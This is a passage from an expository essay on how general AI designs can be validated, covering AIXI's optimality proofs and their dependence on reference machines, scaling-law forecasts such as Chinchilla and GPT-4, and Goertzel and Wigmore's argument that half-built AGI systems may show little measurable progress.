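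ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × μ(e | a)

Here a is a sequence of actions, e is the sequence of percepts that comes back, and μ(e | a) is the probability that environment μ would return those percepts. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum Σ runs over all the environments, and the result, ξ, is AIXI's estimate of how likely the percepts are. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit description gets about 1 in a million.

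As percepts arrive, AIXI gives less weight to environments that assigned them a low probability. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also make the best choices later.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Υ(π) is high when π does well in many environments, especially simple ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the value of Υ in the limit, which makes it hard to base a practical test on Υ.

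### What the proofs establish

The proofs assume that a program could describe the environment, that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that the agent's total discounted reward is finite. They also assume that it has unlimited computing power and that nothing in the environment can damage or alter the agent.

Under these assumptions, AIXI learns to predict. If μ is the true environment, then, as Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, set out the result,

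expected sum of squared prediction errors ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

where an error is the difference between the probability that AIXI gives to a percept and the true probability. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 693. AIXI could therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more about some percept on at most about 69,300 steps on average, even if it ran for ever. But AIXI only learns about the actions it takes. It may stay wrong for ever about what other actions would have led to.

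AIXI also has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because Υ(π) is the reward that π can expect if ξ gives the right probabilities, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this reward.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

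Nobody can run AIXI, because no general procedure finds the shortest programs. Hutter also described a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. At each step it runs every program shorter than l bits for time t and follows the one with the highest provable reward. If l is 100, it has to run about 10³⁰ programs to choose one action.

### How the choice of programming language changes the best action

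The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists replace the language with a reference machine, a simple computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters fairly little for prediction. A program written for one machine can run on another with a translator attached, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K(μ) and raises the limit on AIXI's prediction errors by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee for AIXI's actions.

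An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. Door A always gives a reward of 0.5. Door B either leads to treasure and gives a reward of 1 every time, or is a trap, after which the agent gets 0 forever, whatever it does. The agent considers only these two environments. On reference machine X, the shortest description of the trap is 10 bits long and that of the treasure is 13. The trap therefore has 2³ = 8 times the weight, and the agent gives the treasure a probability of 1/9. On machine Y the lengths are swapped, so the probability is 8/9.

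| Policy | Value if B leads to treasure | Value if B is a trap | Expected value on machine X | Expected value on machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always open B | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

An agent that uses machine X opens door A and receives 0.5. Door A gives 0.5 in either environment, so the agent learns nothing about door B, and the probability of treasure stays at 1/9. The same thing happens at every later step. If door B leads to treasure, the agent misses half the available reward forever, although it never makes a wrong prediction about the door it opens. An agent that uses machine Y opens door B at once. Even the measure of intelligence depends on the machine, since "always open A" scores higher on X and "always open B" scores higher on Y.

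The agent's caution here comes from a three-bit difference in program length, and the agent will never collect the evidence that could correct it. The same caution would be right if door B were a trap. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, had already noted that agents of this kind can fail even when they consider only a few environments and give each some weight.

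Leike and Hutter showed that the same thing can happen to AIXI itself, which considers every computable environment:

1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that returns percepts exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows this policy, and gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
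3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets about 99% of the weight.
4. While the agent follows the policy, its percepts are equally likely with or without the threat of hell. The 99% therefore never changes.
5. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so the agent follows it for as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

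Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogmatic policy gets a third of them right. AIXI will stick to that policy, although it could get half of them right by guessing at random. On a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing has almost the highest possible intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another set of weights, under which AIXItl never takes any action.

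Pareto optimality is an even weaker guarantee. In the example, neither policy beats the other in both environments, so both are Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that responds identically to both until they choose different actions, and from then on gives the policy a reward of 1 and the rival 0. No rival can therefore do at least as well in every environment, so an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal, as AIXI is.

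To exclude unnatural reference machines, Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard one. Others object to weighting environments by simplicity at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

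Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the reference machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, had stated his claims so exactly that he and Leike could show which of them were empty, and this is a point in favour of his method.

### Agents that explore enough

AIXI can go wrong in this way because it may stop exploring too soon. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that explores more. It picks an environment at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Then it updates the probabilities and picks again.

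In the example with the doors, a Thompson sampling agent that uses machine X has a 1 in 9 chance of picking the treasure each time, and when it does, it opens door B. It has about a 91% chance of opening the door within twenty picks. If there is treasure, the agent keeps collecting it from then on.

Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between its future reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero over time. This holds in every environment on the agent's list, whatever positive weights the agent starts with, so the choice of reference machine can delay success but not prevent it. They also proved that the average reward lost per step shrinks to zero, provided that the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting of later rewards meets certain conditions.

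If door B is a trap, the agent will eventually fall into it. Every action then gives zero reward, so no action is better than any other, and the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues say that such optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. The agent even has to explore them, because they might contain treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this a general warning. One of its authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He later realized that he could never be asymptotically optimal, because exploration is dangerous.

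Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues imagine a row of slot machines. One is safe and always pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the safe machine pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others. A Thompson sampling agent that picks again after each pull tries about 500 machines that pay nothing before it finds the best one, which pays only 0.01 more per pull than the safe machine. It then needs roughly 50,000 pulls to make up the loss. An agent like AIXI would keep playing the safe machine if it cared mostly about the near future.

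Thompson sampling also allows the agent to keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq whose mistakes eventually become negligible. But the paper cautions that an agent that destroyed itself on the first step would also meet this standard.

None of these guarantees limits how long an agent can take to start acting well. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, explains that an agent needs time to learn and that how long depends on the environment. An agent proved to act well eventually may therefore still act badly for longer than anyone could wait.

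*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that no program can give even this guarantee for all computable environments. The reason is easiest to see for a program that doesn't use chance. Someone could write an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program, uses the copy to predict each action, and rewards only a different action. The agent would never get a reward, while a different policy could get the full reward every time. This limit doesn't apply to Inq, because it isn't computable either. Its designers note that it would be computable for many smaller sets of environments, such as any finite set.

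### An approximation that played Pacman

It was unclear whether AIXI's theory could help anyone design a practical program until Veness and colleagues built one. They replaced the two parts of AIXI that a computer can't handle. They used a large family of tree-shaped models instead of all possible programs, and each model predicts the next bit from at most 96 recent bits. They also replaced the examination of every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

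Their agent started without the rules and learned nine tasks. On the eight smaller ones it came close to the best possible performance, and it did at least as well as two rival learning programs. Here is what four of the tasks required:

| Task | What the agent had to do | Steps of experience | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | Find one corner without seeing its own position | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
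| Tiger | Listen to learn which of two doors hides a tiger, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent that moved at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | Bet with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth task was a version of Pacman in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

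These results were impressive for a program that received no rules, but the tasks were small. An ordinary child would need far fewer than 500,000 moves to learn to beat a random player at noughts and crosses. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it act randomly to explore. In theory AIXI works out when exploring is worthwhile, but the calculation takes too much computing power unless the agent plans only a few steps ahead.

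Two of the researchers, Joel Veness and David Silver, later worked on a DeepMind team that taught a program to play dozens of Atari games from the images on the screen. That program used a neural network and had no proof of optimality comparable to AIXI's. Today's most capable agents also use neural networks.

So even in the most careful attempt to justify a general agent by proof, researchers sought a demonstration. Veness and colleagues also argued that their agent's average reward would approach the best possible in a restricted set of environments, where the rules stay fixed, only recent events matter and no mistake is permanent. But they admitted the argument wasn't completely rigorous.

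### Agents that are part of their world

A real machine runs on hardware that its surroundings can damage, and may meet other machines like itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game.

Wyeth and Hutter examined an obvious repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as products of the same laws that produce its percepts. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent fails to learn a world in which each percept copies the latest action, which a person would work out almost immediately. After a small change to how the agent calculates probabilities, it learns any world that doesn't involve chance, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether, without this change, the repaired agent would ever choose the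 sequences of actions that cause the failure.

Another problem is that AIXI's prediction bound doesn't apply in a world that contains a second AIXI. The bound assumes that the true environment is among those AIXI considers, all of which are computable. AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains one isn't computable either.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) offers a theory without this gap. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about what other machines with access to the same device will do. It avoids paradoxes by answering some of these questions at random. The oracle lets the agents consider worlds that contain agents like themselves and learn to predict one another.

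Such agents may also choose differently. Suppose two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate, with these invented rewards:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Classical game theory recommends defecting, because an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two agents who follow this advice get 1 each. An agent of the new kind expects its copy to do whatever it does itself, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Philosophers have long disagreed about which choice is rational. A proof that an agent makes the best choice can't settle that disagreement, because "best" has one meaning in classical game theory and another in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues.

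They also prove that their agents eventually choose what is best according to the agents' own beliefs. The agent that never opens door B already does this, so the guarantee alone would not get it to the treasure.

Wyeth and Hutter report that a program could approach one version of the reflective oracle in the limit. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, and an agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to make itself faster. Wyeth and Hutter therefore find it unclear what the theory implies about a machine that improves itself.

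### What carries over to a machine that people can build

AIXI's guarantees don't apply to any real machine, but there are also proofs of what no program can do. These apply to every real machine, so if someone claims to have a program that will eventually act optimally in every computable environment, a reader can reject the claim without looking at the code.

Some positive results also apply to real programs. Veness and colleagues proved that a predictor that combines any list of models will do almost as well as the best model on the list. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the penalty for not knowing which is best is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on the same scale as the limit of 693 in the earlier example. A laptop can run such a predictor. But the proof does not guarantee that any model on the list is good, which people have to find out by testing the predictor on real data.

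An ideal can also serve as a standard, even if no machine reaches it. An engineer can measure that an engine turns 35% of its heat into work and compare this with a limit of 40%. Veness and colleagues could do the same for Kuhn poker, where the best possible result against their opponent was an average of 1/18 of a chip per round. But nobody can calculate what AIXI would achieve at a task such as running a call centre, so nobody can say how far a real machine falls short of it.

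Theorists could try to prove properties of the machines that companies build. Nguyen points out that a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so in principle people can analyse it exactly. In practice, the huge number of parameters and the messiness of real data usually prevent this. He regards formal accounts of intelligence as idealizations worth studying, but not as foundations for the field as mass and charge are for physics.

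AIXI would do well on Rosenbloom's criterion of lawfulness, because Hutter derives an entire agent from a few principles. His proofs also validate some claims completely, such as the limit on prediction errors in a computable environment. But each of these claims depends on assumptions, as do proofs that a machine will be safe. An investor would also want to know how much worse than AIXI a machine with a fixed budget would do and how long it would take to learn, but no theorem about AIXI gives either number.

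## The view that small experiments can predict the large system

An investor who wants to know how well a machine will do on a fixed budget can ask its designers to build some small versions first. This is a middle position between demonstration and theoretical justification, because the evidence comes from machines that run, but the claim is about one that nobody has built. AI companies follow roughly these steps:

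1. Train a series of small, cheap versions of the design and measure how well each one does.
2. Fit a formula to the measurements.
3. Use the formula to state in advance how well an expensive version will do.
4. Build the expensive version and check.

The Wright brothers already had a formula for lift and only needed to measure a coefficient in it. AI researchers mostly have to find the formula too. They call it a scaling law if it predicts a model's error from the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training.

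### A law for the error of a language model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The researchers recorded each model's loss, an error measure that is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They fitted this formula:

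L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens they give

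L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 1.94 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or about 14%. For a perfect predictor, the typical probability would be about 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model with a quarter of the parameters can be trained on four times as much text with the same amount of computation. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the law gives a loss of 1.99. The researchers predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better, then trained one called Chinchilla, with the 70 billion parameters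 and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example. Chinchilla had more than four times as many parameters as any model they had used to fit the law, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, as they had predicted. They also gave Chinchilla a slightly better training algorithm, which may explain some of the improvement.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded from an earlier scaling law that someone with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. They think Kaplan's team went wrong partly by using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well the shorter runs could do.

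The new law also had a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and refitted the same formula.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
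| Loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss for 100 times as many of both | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even less accurate. These errors did not affect Chinchilla itself, because the team had also estimated the best ratio in two other ways, and both gave about 20.

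The two sets of constants give nearly the same predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size. Their predictions differ more for much larger models, and they lead to very different designs. So a law that predicts one model's loss well may still be unreliable for predicting the loss of larger models or choosing a design.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) describes a version with about a quarter of the error of Hoffmann's when both predict large training runs from small ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment in which leaving out E made the predicted loss of a model with 12 billion parameters too low by 0.5, ten times the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

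### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. It used the formula

L = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and a, b and c are fitted constants. OpenAI fitted them to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and it reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

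OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

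Some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI described no advance forecast for the exams it gave GPT-4. One was a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% and its predecessor around the bottom 10%.

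OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or how much computing was used to train it, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast. Researchers outside the company have tried to predict test scores with models that anyone can examine.

### What a correct prediction of loss validates

OpenAI's forecast is good evidence that its engineers understood how loss falls with added computing power in one family of networks. They had trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4. Nguyen's example of a theory with a much wider reach is the theory of gravity, which applies both to falling objects on Earth and to the Moon. Hoffmann's constants apply to transformers trained on a particular mixture of text. Someone with a different design has to measure new constants and can't assume that the same formula will fit.

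A lower loss also doesn't amount to general intelligence. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss falls smoothly towards E as the model and its training text grow, but the formula doesn't identify a size at which the model could learn an unfamiliar job. A steadily falling loss may satisfy people who think that prediction is most of intelligence. It would not satisfy Wang, because the formula describes the model at the end of its training and leaves out how it improves with experience afterwards.

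### Forecasting test scores

Test scores reflect what people want from a general machine more closely than loss does, but they are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores follow a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

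They traced the irregularities to three things that researchers choose:

- **The text.** On a set of questions about short passages, models trained on one collection of web pages seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. When the loss came from computer code instead of web text, the order reversed.
- **The task.** The same two collections gave identical trends on a test of common sense about everyday events.
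- **The set-up.** Two research groups used the same multiple-choice test, but one offered fewer answers to choose from. One group's scores rose smoothly and the other's rose and fell. On another test, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss.

The 39% figure depends on a strict standard, under which a task counted as a failure if its scores improved suddenly. Lourie, Hu and Cho also thought better methods might solve some of these problems.

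Later work supports that expectation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from computing power. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the fraction of answers that are right, after a correction for guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side. A model that gets 25% of its answers right would then improve to 50%, 71% and 84% with each further tenfold increase. Fitted to cheaper runs, the formula predicted the scores of more expensive ones on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was larger, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the largest model used only 6.7 times the computing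 power of the most expensive run in the fit, a short distance compared with OpenAI's factor of 10,000.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted one model's GSM8K results from models in the same family trained with less computing power. The forecasts became reliable only when those models included one trained with roughly a hundredth of the target's computing power. The researchers found a more stable relationship between a model's success rate and the probability it gives to a correct written solution. But using this relationship to forecast an unbuilt model's success rate would require predicting that probability first.

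It is hard to forecast a large model's score if every small model scores zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the models part of each solution. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had a similar effect to a larger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revealing another 20% of each solution raises scores as much as ten times the computing power. A small model that sees 60% of each solution should then score about as well as a model with 1,000 times its computing power and no help. The researchers fitted one formula to the effects of help and model size, then set the help to zero to predict how a large model would score alone.

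A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the typical forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

These improvements are impressive, but the method requires worked solutions. The most accurate forecast also required a stronger model that had seen the solution and could influence the weaker model's choice of words. Nobody could do this for a machine meant to solve quantum gravity, because no solution is known.

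Other forecasters have stopped using formulas or predicting exact scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts other networks' scores, with an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. The network relies partly on how a model's scores have changed so far, so it is better suited to a training run that has begun than to one that hasn't. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) aims only to predict which models will do better than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that developers are likely to reach with a given budget.

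Forecasters can therefore predict many test scores for familiar networks better than the 39% figure suggests. However, they mostly tested their methods on large models that already existed, so they knew roughly what a formula had to fit when they chose it. OpenAI's recorded predictions for HumanEval were a harder test in that respect.

### An emerging theory of deep learning

A scaling law describes a regularity without explaining it, much as Kepler described how the planets move before Newton explained why. A theory more like Newton's would better help engineers predict how an untried design will scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to appear. Nguyen cites this argument as a sign that the field may become more predictable.

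Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics, because it would describe how a network's parameters move during training, as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They give five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse when theorists imagine them as infinitely wide or deep.
- Simple formulas, including scaling laws, describe some overall properties of real networks.
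- Theorists can explain the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters).
- Different networks trained on different data often behave in similar ways.

They predict that the mature theory will start from the basic equations of training, describe averages and other overall quantities rather than every parameter, and give numbers that anyone can check by experiment. They expect it to greatly reduce trial and error in choosing hyperparameters, help people design training data, and give work on AI safety a firmer basis. They also expect major progress in the coming years on problems such as explaining scaling laws.

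Theory and small experiments can already predict a good learning rate for a large network before it is trained. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists learned how the best learning rate changes with a network's size. Engineers can therefore find a good rate on a small network and convert it for a large one, as Krajewski and colleagues did.

It is also a more modest case than predicting what the network will be able to do. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning. They have no doubt that a theory will come, but their evidence is a set of partial results that nobody has yet combined. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted systems, so it would probably be of little use to someone whose design works by explicit rules.

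### Testing a new design, and what it costs

Without a complete theory, someone with a new kind of network can still compare it with an established one at small sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this. It relies on evidence that networks trained on the same data have similar abilities if they reach the same loss, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. The designer can therefore choose the network that reaches a given loss with less computing power, without forecasting test scores.

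The designer has to choose hyperparameters carefully, because small networks are very sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that 7.9% of them came close to the best possible loss for a network with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller network and a 73% chance for the larger. They could not find a usable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings at each size, but they could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. An inventor who tunes the new design more carefully than the old one can easily get a false result.

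Lourie and colleagues tried the method on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. The question was whether a transformer's normalization steps, which keep its internal numbers in a manageable range, should come before or after the main operations in each layer. They trained hundreds of small networks of each design, with 4 million and 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each design. They then checked the laws on networks with 134 million parameters.

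The computation needed to train a model rises with the square of its size if the training text grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters therefore takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. The whole comparison took about as much as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or a thousandth of what Chinchilla took. If a rented chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the comparison would cost about $5,000 and Chinchilla about $5 million, not counting salaries.

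The networks with normalization first were easier to tune and did better at the sizes tested, as the field had already concluded. But the prediction for much larger sizes depended on an assumption about E. The other design was predicted to win eventually if Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own value of E, but not if they assumed the same value for both. Estimates of E varied widely from one sample of runs to another, so they advise researchers to trust the law near the data and not simply to pick the design with the lowest predicted loss. They also knew the accepted answer before they began, so we don't yet know whether the method can settle an open question.

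An inventor could therefore get fairly good evidence about a change to the transformer for $5,000. An inventor whose machine doesn't predict text would get much less from the method, because there would be no loss to compare with a transformer's. That inventor would need something else to measure, which is hard to find if the small version does nothing useful.

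## Whether a half-built general intelligence shows anything

An unfinished machine that does nothing useful may have a bad design, or it may just be unfinished. If partly built machines show signs of progress, people can check a design in stages and abandon it early if those signs are missing. But if general intelligence appears only when nearly everything is in place, they have to build the whole machine before they learn whether the design is any good.

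AGI researchers have argued both for and against judging a half-built system by its test results. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists 14 broad areas of human ability, such as perception, planning and social interaction. It proposes that if a system did well on tasks from 25% of these areas, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they would be almost there. Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, was one of the paper's twelve authors, but a year earlier he and Jared Wigmore had argued that a half-built machine with a sound design might do badly on any test.

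### Goertzel and Wigmore's argument

Researchers broadly accept some tests for a finished human-level AGI, such as earning a university degree under the same rules as other students. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) asked why nobody had found a good test for a half-built one. One candidate is the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American house, finds the coffee and the machine, and works out which buttons to press. Others are answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning any video game by playing it.

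For each of these tests, some researchers think it captures the central problem of AGI, while others expect that a narrow program could pass it with tricks. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to find out who was right except to have many people try hard for a long time. Goertzel's own papers differ in emphasis. In one of them, Adams and colleagues wrote that the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because nobody could program in advance the movements for every kitchen and coffee maker.

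Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty comes from general intelligence itself. They called a property "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built. They thought general intelligence was tricky partly because of cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that it depends on several components working together and largely disappears when some are missing. In their simplified example, a machine with ten components has human-level intelligence. With eight of them it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They expected that different sets of components could work, rather than one fixed list of ten.

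*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) offers one reason components might need each other so badly. Each kind of memory has its own way of creating knowledge, and each can face too many possibilities to search unless the others help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasoning program needs six steps to solve a problem and has ten options at each step. It may have to check a million chains of reasoning (10⁶), so it would look useless if tested alone. If a memory of similar problems narrows the options to two per step, only 64 chains remain (2⁶).

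Synergy by itself doesn't make intermediate tests impossible, because six components might still do better than anything else available. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore added a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They supposed that for any given task, some much simpler program does better than the six components. They found this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to make, and probably more complicated, than one that works alone. This matched their experience with OpenCog, which combines several memory systems, each with its own learning process.

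If tricky cognitive synergy is real, every intermediate test favours narrow programs over a sound but unfinished AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They wrote that two thirds of a human brain may not be much use, and that the same may be true of two thirds of an AGI.

The comparison with brains is weaker than it looks. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still talk and go to school. The two halves duplicate many of each other's functions, so this isn't quite like removing two components out of ten. But the human brain also evolved through simpler brains, each of which had to keep an animal alive.

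### A toy comparison

A toy comparison with invented numbers shows how much depends on the way components combine. A machine has ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 1. In one version the machine's performance is the product of the ten qualities, and in the other it is their average.

| Quality of each component | Performance as a product | Performance as an average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
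| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a narrow program scores 0.4 on the same test. If the machine's performance is the average of its components, it already beats the narrow program with every component at 0.5. If performance is their product, the machine still loses with every component at 0.9 and wins only when all are above about 0.91, so most of the visible improvement comes at the end. The product is a harsher assumption than Goertzel and Wigmore's example, since a machine with one component at zero scores zero.

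Even in the multiplicative version, every improvement to a component makes the machine better, but the gain can be too small to notice. If its makers raise one component from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave the others at 0.5, performance rises by 20%, from about 0.00098 to 0.00117. If these numbers are success rates, the makers would need more than 200,000 attempts before the change and as many after it to be reasonably sure of the difference.

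The makers could avoid this problem if they had good substitutes for the other nine components. With those at 1, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise performance from 0.5 to 0.9. For practical reasons, Adams and colleagues suggested something similar in one of their proposed tests, in which an AGI attends a high school class through a virtual world and hidden people do its speech recognition and other perception if necessary. This works for a component such as hearing, but it would work much less well for reasoning or learning, because the hidden people would then be supplying most of the intelligence.

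### Loosemore's mapping

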